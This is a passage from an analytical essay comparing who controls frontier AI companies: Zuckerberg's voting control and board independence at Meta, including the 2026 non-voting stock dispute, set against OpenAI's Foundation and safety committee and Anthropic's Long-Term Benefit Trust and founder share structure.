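In his September post, Zuckerberg also argues that labs will be careful without an agreement to slow down. He says people won't use agents that don't do what they ask, so a lab that neglects alignment (making AI act as intended) will fall behind. He adds that labs face "significant liability" if their models cause harm.

A company that needs its users' trust has a good reason to avoid harming them. Someone whose agent leaks family photos can notice, complain and switch to a competitor. That incentive is weak when the harm falls on third parties, because a fraudster may be happy with an agent that does exactly what he asks. In his August essay, *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg defines alignment as making agents share a person's goals and values, within legal and safety boundaries. Customers have little reason to reward a company for those boundaries, which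 protect other people.

Liability is meant to protect other people harmed by Meta's AI decisions, but a victim must prove that the company caused the harm. That will be hard if strangers have altered an open-weights model before using it. Zuckerberg would bear only part of any damages Meta paid, since the other shareholders would bear most of them. At a company without founder control, the board might also fire the chief executive after a large judgment.

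Both pressures exist at every AI company, whoever controls it. They may reduce the danger of leaving one person in charge, but they are not reasons to prefer that arrangement. A leader who could be dismissed would face that threat as well as both pressures.

### A balance of power among labs and users

The August essay gives a broader theory of safety. Zuckerberg argues that because people want different things, no single superintelligence, meaning AI beyond human ability, could serve everyone. It would have to put some people's values ahead of others'. He concludes that safety has to come from spreading the technology widely rather than from perfecting one benevolent system. People, businesses and labs could then check one another, as competing interests do in a democracy.

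He illustrates this with the example of a superintelligent lawyer. If only one person had one, they could win cases they deserved to lose, but if everyone did, courts would be fairer than they are now. He applies the same reasoning to computer security, where a single owner of superintelligence could break into almost anything, but universal access would let people find and repair the weaknesses. He thinks the most dangerous course is for leading labs to train powerful models and keep them for themselves. In Axios' *Zuckerberg* interview, he said he worries more about centralization than about any of the specific risks others raise.

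This is a serious argument, and it supports some things that reduce Meta's own power, such as releasing model weights that people can download and run without Meta's permission. Several strong labs with different values are also less alarming than one.

The lawyer example works because both sides have equal tools in the same court. A biological attack is different, since an attacker needs to succeed only once while defenders have to protect everyone, perhaps with a vaccine that takes months to make. Zuckerberg concedes that there are few precedents for judging this risk. He proposes controls on dangerous materials, faster approval of treatments and a change of strategy if harmful examples begin to emerge, though Meta could not then withdraw weights it had already published.

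His theory also makes him wary of delay. He writes that any policy slowing American model releases, "even by a month", could add significant risk to American leadership, though he accepts that a lab with a longer lead might be wise to take more time. The Muse delay does not contradict this, because Meta kept releasing models. For the same reason, it is weak evidence that he would hold back a frontier model when a rival was close behind.

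The largest gap concerns Meta itself. A user can direct a personal agent, but if it runs on Meta's servers, the company still chooses the model and can change it. Meta might lose ground to other labs after a bad choice, but that competition gives no one inside the company the power to stop it. Zuckerberg takes democratic institutions as his model, but democracies also divide power within a government rather than relying on rival governments to restrain a president. He accepts part of this point. In the essay, he acknowledges that Meta is founder-controlled, says that no one, himself included, should decide alone how superintelligence is deployed, and promises the board a say over model releases.

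## The case for binding an AI company to a mission

A third group wants final authority over frontier AI to rest with a body that has no profit motive and a legal duty to a stated purpose. They would not leave it to a founder or to shareholders, because neither can be relied on to give up a profitable release that would harm outsiders.

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most kinds of work, benefits all of humanity. When the company later proposed to end the nonprofit's control, a group of former employees and AI-policy lawyers organized against the plan. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, their appeal to state officials, defends nonprofit control as a way to use market forces without letting them override the charitable purpose. The group also points out that OpenAI's mission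 is to make sure AGI turns out well, not to build it. A company with that mission may serve it by waiting. The OpenAI Charter, which states the company's principles, commits OpenAI to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI first and to start helping that project.

In the earlier example, where a release's harm to outsiders far exceeds its profit, a trustee with no shares gains nothing from going ahead and has a duty to weigh the harm. Her α in Bebchuk and Kastiel's formula is zero, so she also loses nothing if she blocks a good product or neglects the job. Because ownership gives her no reason to decide well, the mission view depends on how she was chosen, what the law requires of her, and who can sue her.

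### What the law asks of a public benefit corporation

OpenAI's operating company and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, are both Delaware public benefit corporations. Section 365 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires their directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit named in the charter. Directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation such as Meta have no such duty.

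The duty is loose, so the law lets directors put safety ahead of profit but rarely forces them to. A director satisfies the duty with any informed and disinterested decision that at least one person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve. This is close to the business judgment rule, the presumption that already protects ordinary boards. A board that read a safety assessment would probably satisfy the duty whether it released a risky model or held it back.

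Directors also face little personal risk if they get the balance wrong. Delaware companies can shield directors from damages for carelessness, though not for disloyalty or bad faith. Under section 365, a failure to balance doesn't count as disloyalty or bad faith if the director has no conflict of interest and the charter doesn't say otherwise.

Only stockholders can sue to enforce the balance. Under section 367 they must own, alone or together, at least 2% of the shares or, at a listed company, $2 million worth of stock if that is less. Directors must consider the people their company affects but owe them no duty, so someone harmed by a model cannot sue on the ground that the board gave too little weight to safety. Ordinary injury claims are a separate matter. A practical argument for this restriction is that a large AI company affects so many people that a general right to sue could put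 every product decision before a judge. But the restriction leaves enforcement to investors, whose profit motive the legal form is meant to temper, and an investor could equally sue because the board had cared too much about the mission.

Going public has made it far easier for Anthropic's shareholders to sue over its mission. The company listed on Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. At the offer price of $83 a share, it was worth about $1.1 trillion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Before the listing, plaintiffs would have needed to own 2% of the company, or about $22 billion of stock at that price. Now they need $2 million of stock, or about 24,100 shares at the same price, which a small foundation or a few worried employees could hold.

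The form has two further weaknesses. Unless its charter or bylaws require more, a public benefit corporation has to report on its progress only every two years, and only to its stockholders. The subchapter also sets no special majority for dropping the public benefit, so the ordinary rule for charter amendments applies. If Meta became a public benefit corporation, Zuckerberg would still control the votes that could reverse the change. Partly for this reason, OpenAI and Anthropic have each added a separate body with power over the board.

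### OpenAI: a foundation above the company

OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise money. In December 2024 it proposed to turn the business into an independent public benefit corporation and leave the nonprofit to run charitable programs. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, were already reviewing its plans. OpenAI kept the nonprofit in control under pressure from them, and completed a revised reorganization of its ownership on October 28, 2025. The nonprofit is now the OpenAI Foundation, and the business is OpenAI Group PBC.

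When the deal closed, the Foundation held 26% of the company, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors 47%, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. The Foundation's stake was then worth about $130 billion. By December 2026 the Foundation had become the largest charity in the United States, with $167 billion, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), which cites the New York Times.

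The Foundation therefore has a financial interest in OpenAI. It also holds a warrant, a right to receive more shares, which pays out if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) objects that the warrant gives the Foundation a reason to favor speed when the public might need caution. A charity can spend its gains on causes such as curing diseases, so the money doesn't enrich its directors, but it could still make them reluctant to stop a profitable product.

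The Foundation controls the company through a separate class of stock, Class N, rather than through its 26% equity stake. Class N gives the Foundation's board the sole power to appoint the company's directors and the power to remove them at any time. Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, notes that the Foundation would keep this control even if it sold its whole equity stake. Zuckerberg, by contrast, would lose his majority if he sold enough of his stock.

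Other shareholders can also remove directors, an exception that OpenAI's own summary leaves out. Not For Private Gain found that the company's charter allows shareholders to dismiss a director by a two-thirds vote, though outside holders cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If the Foundation voted a 26% stake against a removal, the others would need about 90% of the remaining shares, and they could not choose the replacement.

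OpenAI's directors work under a stricter rule on safety than the balancing duty. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed the day before the recapitalization, requires the company's charter to make directors consider only the mission, and not stockholders' financial interests, on safety and security issues. The balancing duty still applies to other decisions. Not For Private Gain criticizes the rule for not clearly covering lobbying, where commercial interests may also conflict with the mission. OpenAI has not publicly explained what counts as "safety and security".

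The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee applies this rule. It can require the company to reduce a risk and can halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. A contract between the Foundation and the company is supposed to give the committee an effective right of approval. The committee's chairman, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board but can attend its meetings and receives its safety information. Kolter testified in court in May 2026 that the committee had used its authority at least twice.

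### The attorneys general as enforcers

OpenAI's structure also partly solves the problem that outsiders cannot sue. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". The public has no vote at OpenAI and no right to enforce the balancing duty, but the attorney general can go to court on its behalf if the Foundation's directors neglect their duties. Not For Private Gain argues that such neglect could include failing, for commercial reasons, to halt a dangerous release.

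The attorneys general also obtained specific commitments. The company needs the Foundation's written approval before it changes its mission, sells material assets or creates most kinds of new stock that can vote for directors. The Foundation must give California at least 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a change of mission or a reduction in its Class N rights. It must also pay the reasonable costs of any experts the attorney general hires to review the change. OpenAI must publish a report on its mission every year, and senior executives must be available to meet California's officials each quarter. OpenAI cannot end the agreement without California's written consent, and a San Francisco court would hear any dispute over it.

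These terms give the officials information and a basis for a lawsuit, but no vote on whether OpenAI releases a model and no veto over the changes it must tell them about. An attorney general who dislikes a proposed change has three weeks to persuade OpenAI or ask a judge to intervene. OpenAI could release a model without notifying them.

The greater weakness is that the Foundation mostly supervises itself. All of its directors except Kolter also sat on the company's board in September 2026. The same person may owe a duty to humanity as a Foundation director and also to investors as a company director. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* adds that the directors largely defer to Sam Altman, the chief executive. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory", because he saw no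 evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Kolter's testimony has since weakened that claim, but it doesn't remove the conflict between a director's two roles.

OpenAI promised to have a second director serve only on the Foundation's board by late October 2026. It had not named one by September, according to Not For Private Gain (2026). The two directors it added in July, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, joined both boards. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) links their appointment to the company's plans for a listing. OpenAI's website presents both directors' businesses as customers, and the company's board decides which of its own members count as independent.

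The recapitalization also made Altman harder to dismiss. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026) reports an analysis by David Schizer, a Columbia law professor who testified for Elon Musk in his lawsuit against OpenAI. Previously, a simple majority of the nonprofit's board could remove the chief executive, but the new bylaws require two thirds of the company's nonemployee directors. If nobody else has left since July, the company has eight such directors, so removing Altman would take six votes and three directors could block it. The Foundation could get around the rule by replacing directors first, but its board has mostly the same members as the company's, so it would have to act against colleagues.

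OpenAI has not yet listed its shares. It filed a draft of its IPO paperwork on June 8, 2026, according to Wheatley (2026) in *OpenAI confidentially files its IPO paperwork*. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has said he thinks the company will be ready to go public in 2027, according to Sostav's *OpenAI будет готова к выходу на IPO в 2027 году*. A listing would not by itself end the Foundation's power, since the company cannot change the Class N stock in ways that disadvantage the Foundation without the Foundation's approval. But the Foundation may choose to give up that stock. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that both Class N and the safety committee's contractual rights will survive.

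### Anthropic: a trust beside the founders

Anthropic's seven co-founders started the company in 2021 and created its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. The Trust has no financial claim on Anthropic, but it holds one special share, Class T, which lets it elect and remove four of the company's seven directors.

The Trust is designed to have five independent trustees who know fields such as AI safety, national security and public policy, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. When Anthropic announced the Trust in 2023, it said trustees would serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who works in global health, chairs it, and Anthropic has announced that Ben Bernanke, the former head of the Federal Reserve, has joined. Because trustees choose one another, neither investors nor founders can fill the Trust with allies through an ordinary election, but the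 public also cannot replace trustees who do the job badly.

Anthropic's prospectus, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), became public on October 26 and sets out five classes of stock. Class A, which the public buys, has one vote a share. A single Class F share, held by a company called Founder LLC, carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the three directors whom the Trust does not choose. Anthropic has combined a mission body with founder control, and the headline of Lichtenberg (2026), *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, fairly describes the founder-control part.

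The founders together own about 1.7 billion Class A shares, including some options. At the offer price, that is about 13% of the company, almost the same as Zuckerberg's share of Meta. Bebchuk and Kastiel's worry about controllers who bear little of the losses therefore applies wherever the founders have the deciding vote. Under the prospectus, the founders' votes also don't depend on how much stock they hold, and new stock cannot dilute those votes, as UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* reports, citing CNBC. A founder could in principle sell most of their stock and keep an equal say.

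In other respects the founders have less power than Zuckerberg. Each continuing founder has one vote on how Founder LLC uses its share, so no founder can decide alone, and presumably at least four of the seven must agree. Even all seven together elect only a minority of the board.

The Trust's power over Anthropic's products is indirect. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the Trust cannot itself dismiss Dario Amodei, the chief executive. It would have to persuade the directors it elects to do so, or replace them with people who would. It would also have to work through the directors to stop a model release. Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, made up of Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, but the Trust lacks the direct power to halt a release that OpenAI's safety committee has. Changing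 directors can correct a pattern of bad decisions, but it is a slow way to stop a decision that management will carry out next week.

Anthropic said in 2023 that a sufficiently large supermajority of stockholders could amend the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent, which it presented as a safeguard in case the experiment failed. Under the 2026 share structure, employees who are not founders have a separate class of shares that votes on limited matters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from a close reading of the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. If he is right, insiders can remove the Trust on their own, but outside investors cannot.

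He also expects the founders to run the company indefinitely, with the Trust taking over once enough of them have left. Under the prospectus, Anthropic's board will become staggered when most founders have gone and Class F has ended, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, which carries a Reuters report. Meta's charter has a similar provision. If the Class T share passes to someone with no commitment to the mission, Anthropic's directors will still have to follow the company's public-benefit provisions.

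Like Meta, Anthropic is a controlled company under Nasdaq's rules, because the Trust elects most of its board. Unlike Meta, Anthropic uses the exemptions that this status allows, so that Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, can sit on the committee that handles nominations and governance. Meta would therefore rate higher by the exchange's independence tests alone, even though Zuckerberg's votes decide every seat on its board.

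### Whether investors can bargain the mission away

The main objection to binding an AI company to a mission is that frontier AI costs more than any charity can pay, and investors can ask the company to give up its mission in return for funding. Even without votes, they can make their next investment conditional on a change in the company's rules.

OpenAI's history supports the objection. Its earlier structure limited investors' profits, promised the excess to the nonprofit, and reserved AGI for the nonprofit to govern. OpenAI had dropped all three terms by the end of October 2025. It says the new structure lets it raise capital and attract staff. The nonprofit's board could have refused the change, but it approved it unanimously. A legal power to refuse protects a mission only if the people who hold it are willing to use it. A board that believes the company will fail without more money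 may sincerely conclude that approving such a change serves the mission.

Anthropic will face the same pressure. The Tech Portal reports that Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September 2026, before it raised $81.3 billion in its share offering. It has promised to spend about $895 billion, nearly all on computing and infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due within a year. It will have to earn most of the rest or raise more from investors.

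The designers' answer is to settle who controls the votes before investors buy in. People who bought Anthropic's Class A shares in November knew that they could not outvote the founders or choose most of the board. The company also warned them in its prospectus that it might delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of its public benefit, so they have no good reason to complain if it does. On the day of the listing, Dario Amodei promised to take as long as necessary over safety and said, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*.

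This answer works against shareholders who try to force a change, but less well against insiders who come to want one. Anthropic's founders and employees may care more about its mission than anyone else, but they also own a great deal of its stock, and on Mowshowitz's reading they are the people who can overrule the Trust. OpenAI's answer is better on this point because it adds an outsider. California's attorney general owns no shares, and OpenAI cannot cancel the agreement without his consent. But he and Delaware's attorney general accepted the loss of the profit limits and of the nonprofit's claim to govern AGI in exchange for firmer safety rules.

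Alphabet and xAI are under founder control, as Meta is, so OpenAI and Anthropic offer the clearer comparison with Zuckerberg's position:

| | Meta | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who elects the board | Zuckerberg, with 60.8% of the votes | The Foundation, through its Class N stock | The Trust elects four of seven directors; the founders' 50.1% decides the other three |
| Who can remove the chief executive | The board, but Zuckerberg can then replace the directors | Two thirds of the company's nonemployee directors, whom the Foundation can replace | The board; the Trust can act only by changing the directors it elects |
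| Who can stop a release | Zuckerberg, or a board willing to refuse him | Management, the company's board or the Foundation's safety committee | Management or the board |
| Who can change the rules | Zuckerberg alone for the bylaws; Zuckerberg and the board for the charter | The company, but only with the Foundation's approval on its mission and Class N rights, after notice to the attorneys general | Founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, on Mowshowitz's reading |
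| Who can sue | Shareholders, for breach of fiduciary duty | Shareholders, for breach of fiduciary duty; holders of 2% over the balancing duty; attorneys general over the Foundation's duties and undertakings | Shareholders, for breach of fiduciary duty; holders of $2 million of stock over the balancing duty |

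## Whether Meta's board can refuse its chief executive

Defenders of Meta's arrangement point out that eleven of the twelve directors nominated in 2026 are independent. Critics answer that all eleven depend on Zuckerberg's votes for their seats. Both statements are true because "independent" can mean that a director passes Nasdaq's test, that she has no business or personal ties to Meta or Zuckerberg, or that she could vote against him and keep her seat. All eleven pass Nasdaq's test. Most have some connection to Meta, though often a minor one, and none could stay on the board if Zuckerberg wanted them gone.

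### What Nasdaq's test allows

Nasdaq does not count a director as independent if the company employs her or did so in the past three years. She also fails the test if she is an executive of another firm and payments between that firm and the company exceed 5% of the recipient's annual revenue or $200,000, whichever is more. The board decides for itself whether any other relationship would interfere with a director's judgment. Meta's directors therefore rule on one another's independence, at least once a year.

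Hock Tan's case shows how much this test permits. Tan is chief executive of Broadcom, a chip company, and Meta announced in February 2024 that he would join its board (Meta, 2024). In 2025 Meta paid Broadcom about $2.3 billion for components and design work. That would exceed the 5% limit only if Broadcom's revenue were below $46 billion, and it is higher. The board concluded that the dealings did not affect Tan's judgment.

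Tan also sat on the audit and privacy committee, which reviews transactions between Meta and its own directors. Meta's policy required either that he step aside when a Broadcom deal came up or that the committee pass the deal to another committee. Glass Lewis (2025), which advises investors on how to vote, still recommended withholding votes from Tan because he was an "Affiliate/Insider on a committee".

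Tan and Tracey Travis, another member of that committee, gave notice on April 8, 2026 that they were leaving the board. Six days later, Meta and Broadcom announced a larger partnership, with a commitment to develop chips providing more than one gigawatt of computing capacity, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta, Broadcom Deepen Ties on Chips; Tan Departs Meta Board* (2026). Tan's departure ended his conflict of interest, which the larger partnership would have increased.

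### Business and personal ties

The connections below come from Meta's 2026 proxy statement.

| Director and year of joining | Main position | Connection to Meta or Zuckerberg |
|---|---|---|
| Peggy Alford, 2019 | Finance chief of eBay | Former finance chief of the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative; eBay buys Meta's advertising |
| Marc Andreessen, 2008 | Co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm | His firm part-owned WaveForms AI, which Meta bought in 2025 |
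| John Arnold, 2024 | Co-founder of Arnold Ventures, a philanthropy | None listed |
| Patrick Collison, 2025 | Co-founder and head of Stripe, a payments company | Stripe processes payments for Meta and buys advertising; Meta invested in funds that included an entity he part-owned; former Meta adviser |
| John Elkann, 2024 | Head of Exor, an investment company | Stellantis, the carmaker he chairs, buys advertising |
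| Drew Houston, 2020 | Co-founder and head of Dropbox | Dropbox stores data for Meta and buys advertising |
| Nancy Killefer, 2020 | Retired McKinsey partner | None listed |
| Robert Kimmitt, 2020 | Lawyer at WilmerHale | WilmerHale does legal work for Meta |
| Charles Songhurst, 2024 | Technology investor | Former Meta adviser |
| Dana White, 2024 | Head of the Ultimate Fighting Championship (UFC) | Meta has a sponsorship agreement with the UFC, which buys advertising |
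| Tony Xu, 2022 | Co-founder and head of DoorDash | DoorDash buys advertising |

Many of these ties are weak. Most large consumer companies advertise on Facebook and Instagram, and Meta says the directors' companies bought on standard terms. Kimmitt's firm earned less than 4% of its 2025 revenue from Meta. He is not a partner there, does none of its work for Meta, and has no say in which lawyers Meta hires.

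Alford's tie to Zuckerberg is more personal. She ran finances and operations at the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, the philanthropic organization of Zuckerberg and his wife, Priscilla Chan, from 2017 until 2019, the year she joined Meta's board. She now chairs the committee that evaluates him and recommends who should sit on the board. She left the Initiative seven years ago and has since held senior jobs at PayPal and eBay. But her old job tied her to Zuckerberg himself, and Nasdaq's independence test mainly covers ties to the company.

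Andreessen's firm invests in technology start-ups and Meta buys them, so he has a reason to stay on good terms with Meta. Meta did not list its purchase of WaveForms among its related-party transactions, which suggests that it did not think his own interest in the sale was material. He also sits on the risk and strategy committee, which reviews new lines of business and partnerships.

Five of the eleven founded or co-founded companies, and Collison, Houston and Xu still run theirs. Meta counts their understanding of the "dynamics of a founder-led company" as a qualification. They may well judge a long technical project better than a career banker would. They also have more reason than most people to sympathize with a founder who doesn't want to be second-guessed. That sympathy doesn't make them dependent on Zuckerberg, though, and he may listen to a fellow founder more than to anyone else.

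Dina Powell McCormick's career at Meta shows another limit of the Nasdaq test. She left the board in December 2025, eight months after joining it, and became president and vice chairman in January, according to Евроком's *Meta назначава Дина Пауъл Маккормик за президент и вицепрезидент* (2026). Her job includes finding partners to finance Meta's investments. She also helps lead Meta Compute, its infrastructure group, and in October Meta widened her responsibilities again, as BFM Bourse's *Meta : Joel Kaplan quittera le groupe en 2027* reports. A director who hopes to join management has a reason not to antagonize the chief executive, and a test based on past and present jobs cannot detect it. None of this proves that Powell McCormick was a lenient director.

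### Keeping a seat after a disagreement

Meta's directors have some formal control over who joins them. The board may nominate only people whom its compensation, nominating and governance committee has recommended. Alford, Elkann, Houston and Xu make up that committee, so Zuckerberg cannot add an ally to the company's list of candidates on his own. But he can bypass the list by replacing directors through written consent, and the four committee members, like the other directors, need his votes to stay on the board. All twelve nominees stood for election at the May 2026 annual meeting (Meta, 2026), and his votes alone were enough to elect them.

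Meta's independent directors can refuse Zuckerberg even though he can remove them. They could outvote him eleven to one on any question before the board, and losing their seats would not ruin them, since they run large companies or have already made their fortunes. They would lose influence over Meta and perhaps his goodwill. Dismissing Kimmitt or Killefer over a safety dispute would also hurt Zuckerberg, because it would reveal the dispute to investors and regulators.

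Meta's board has less leverage than most because Zuckerberg takes a salary of $1 and receives no bonus or stock awards that directors could cut or withhold. Its remaining formal sanction is to dismiss him as chief executive, but he could respond by removing the directors.

Kimmitt, the lead independent director, can help his colleagues act together. He leads a session without management at every regular board meeting and can call separate ones. There, a director who doubts a plan can find out whether others share the doubt before raising it with Zuckerberg. Kimmitt is a former deputy secretary of the US Treasury and sits on none of the standing committees. Meta says it modeled his role on that of an independent chairman, but Zuckerberg still presides when the full board meets.

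### Which directors oversee AI

Meta reorganized its board committees in June 2025 and divided oversight of AI between two of them. The audit and privacy committee oversees "product compliance", which covers generative AI (systems that produce text, images and other content), cybersecurity and the well-being of young users. It also supervises the company's accounts, its legal compliance and the privacy program that the FTC requires. Killefer chairs the committee, and Alford and Arnold joined her in May 2026. Killefer and Arnold are the only two directors with no listed connection to Meta, so judged by those connections alone, this is the board's most independent committee.

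The risk and strategy committee reviews Meta's strategic priorities, including technology, product development and new businesses. It advises the board on how to balance growth against risk. Songhurst chairs it, and Andreessen, Arnold and White are members.

| Body | Meetings in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Full board | 8 |
| Audit and privacy committee, from June | 5 |
| The two committees it replaced, until June | 9 |
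| Risk and strategy committee, from June | 2 |

The full board met eight times, a respectable number given that Meta's governance guidelines call for about one meeting a quarter, plus special meetings as needed. Attendance was adequate, with all but two of the incumbent directors going to at least 75% of their meetings. The other two, Elkann and White, went to at least 70%, and Meta says they had unavoidable conflicts.

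The risk and strategy committee's two meetings seem few given the speed of AI development. Meta released Muse Spark models in April, July and August 2026. A committee that meets about once a quarter cannot review each release beforehand without scheduling special meetings.

The committees' listed duties also don't require them to approve an AI model before release or decide whether to publish its weights. The lists don't mention tests for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, or harm to people who don't use Meta's products. "Compliance" covers these risks only where a law or an internal rule already addresses them, so Meta can skip a test that no rule requires and still comply.

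Directors also depend on management for their information. Senior managers identify the main risks and report the most significant to the board, which can consult outside advisers. The audit committee oversees the choice of an independent assessor who examines Meta's privacy practices every two years. Meta lists no equivalent assessor for its AI models, whereas OpenAI has a safety committee that can halt a release.

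These summaries cover the committees' principal duties, and directors may discuss other matters. A board can also demand a safety test without a committee charter. But a written duty would oblige someone to raise the subject even when the chief executive would rather move on, and Meta had announced nothing of that kind until Zuckerberg's August promise of a say over releases.

### The board's account of its own work

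In his letter to shareholders in the proxy statement, Kimmitt writes that the board "provided active oversight" of AI strategy and infrastructure. He lists investing in talent and technology, using AI in existing products, developing frontier models, and expanding computing capacity through strategic and financial transactions. The letter shows that these subjects came before the directors, but it gives no example of a plan they changed, delayed or rejected.

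The board gave a little more detail when it opposed a proposal from the National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative shareholder group, for a report on the data Meta uses to train AI. It said the audit and privacy committee regularly meets managers to discuss AI, including the responsible use of data, and that committee chairs report to the full board. Meta also has an internal review process that assesses how new products use and protect data. The directors therefore called the report unnecessary, but shareholders cannot tell from their answer whether these procedures have ever stopped anything.

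The same problem arises with Scale AI, a company that prepares data for training AI models. Meta invested about $14 billion in it in June 2025 and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead Meta's AI work. Kimmitt's phrase "key talent and technologies" fits that deal, but he does not name it. Nor does he say in his letter whether the directors bargained over the price, questioned the choice of Wang or simply approved what Zuckerberg had negotiated.

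CNA reports that Meta forecast capital expenditure of $135 billion to $145 billion for 2026, roughly double the $72 billion it had announced for 2025. In late 2025 the board and management together concluded that Meta's AI plans would need substantial outside money, according to Mint's *Mark Zuckerberg's Meta deal explained*. Rijo (2026) puts the amount in the hundreds of billions in *Meta's forecasts show it must raise hundreds of billions*. The directors then fought at length over Zuckerberg's votes, and Mint's account does not mention any attempt to shrink the AI program.

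### The fight over non-voting stock

The dispute over the Class C plan is the clearest recorded case of Meta's directors resisting Zuckerberg. He accepted the idea of non-voting stock but insisted that neither issuing new shares nor selling his own should weaken his control. The three directors who led the negotiations thought it unfair to other shareholders that he could sell his shares and keep the same power.

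In June 2026, Meta directors proposed sunset clauses that Zuckerberg later rejected. One would have ended his extra votes if his holding fell below half of what he owned when Meta issued new stock. Rzeczpospolita's *Zuckerberg może decydować o Mecie nawet po śmierci*, citing the Washington Post, reports that his lawyer told the directors he would not give up power as part of a proposal meant to strengthen the company.

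The talks stalled over the summer. Mint, drawing on Meta's filing, says Zuckerberg's representatives repeatedly raised the possibility of a large stock award for him. He also spoke several times of leaving California, where a proposed wealth tax gave him a reason to sell shares. Directors worried that his departure would hurt the company. By early September, the three negotiators were discussing what to do if he refused to change his position, including "resignation from the board". Zuckerberg then told a larger group of directors over dinner that he would put his Palo Alto house up for sale in four days. The directors sped up, and the two sides had mostly agreed by mid-September.

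The directors did win some concessions. Zuckerberg agreed to remain a California resident for eight years, with some exceptions, and accepted limits on selling his new shares. Further Class C dividends under the agreement will depend on what Meta's *Information Statement* (2026) calls "extraordinary stock price targets". He also received no pay package. But the directors got no sunset clause, and he kept about 60.6% of the votes. On October 20, companies through which he holds his stock, which together held 56.1% of the votes, approved the plan by written consent.

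Critics can fairly call this a defeat on the point that mattered most. Shareholders soon sued to block the plan (Dina, 2026, *Meta shareholders sue Zuckerberg to block his non-voting share plan*), and they are suing the directors as well as Zuckerberg (Law360, *Meta Investors Say No-Vote Stock Plan Benefits Zuckerberg*). Defenders can answer that the directors did more than obey Zuckerberg, because they held out for months, discussed resigning and obtained terms he had not offered, even though they owed him their seats.

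The directors had unusual leverage in this case. The new class required a charter amendment, so Zuckerberg could not create it without the board. He also stood to gain personally, and a deal that independent directors have negotiated is easier to defend in court. Replacing the negotiators halfway through would have weakened that defense.

Neither source of leverage normally exists when Meta releases an AI model, because a release involves no charter amendment and Zuckerberg isn't bargaining with the company over his own stock. He can approve a release as chief executive unless the directors step in, so they would have to start the confrontation themselves, perhaps within days. The Class C talks are good evidence that some directors will resist him over shareholders' money, but much weaker evidence that they would do so over a model's safety.

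### What silence can prove

The Class C dispute also shows how little outsiders can infer from a board's public unity. In April 2026 the directors opposed an equal-vote proposal from NorthStar AM, an investment firm, and told shareholders that the existing share structure was in their best interests. NorthStar replied in its *Shareholder Rebuttal to Meta Platforms, Inc.'s Opposition Statement* (2026). Two months later, three of the same directors privately asked Zuckerberg to accept an end to his extra votes if certain events occurred. The directors' positions are compatible, since NorthStar wanted to phase out the extra votes within about seven years regardless of events, but the April statement gave shareholders no reason to expect the June request.

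Meta's October notice likewise says the special committee recommended the plan unanimously. The public learned about the threats and the talk of resignation only because Meta had to send shareholders a filing about the charter change and included the history of the negotiations. Meta does not have to send shareholders such a filing when it releases a model.

Directors' departures are also a poor guide to disagreement on the board. American securities rules require a company to report a director's disagreement if an executive knows that is why the director is leaving. Meta (2026) reported Tan's and Travis's departures under a separate paragraph of the same form, which covers ordinary exits. This is some evidence that neither left over a dispute. But directors can avoid the disclosure by giving another reason, such as a lack of time, and many would rather leave quietly than argue publicly with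 a company they may deal with again.

Meta's board changed considerably around 2019 and 2020, when four of the present directors joined. The *Stipulation of Settlement* (2025), a court document from the shareholder litigation over privacy, lists the people shareholders sued in May 2020. Eight of them, including Kenneth Chenault, Reed Hastings and Sheryl Sandberg, had served as directors but were no longer on the board by 2026. Shareholders blamed them for failures of oversight, but the lawsuit does not show that any of them left because of a quarrel with Zuckerberg. Directors also leave boards for new jobs or because they have served long enough.

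The board's public silence about AI could therefore mean that Zuckerberg drops risky plans after a private call from Kimmitt, or that the directors listen to a presentation and approve whatever he has decided. To show that the board restrains him, its defenders need at least one case in which Meta delayed a model, withheld a set of weights or cut a budget because directors insisted. The talks over Class C stock provide a comparable example, but it concerns share sales, not AI.

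## The 2026 promise to give the board a say over model releases

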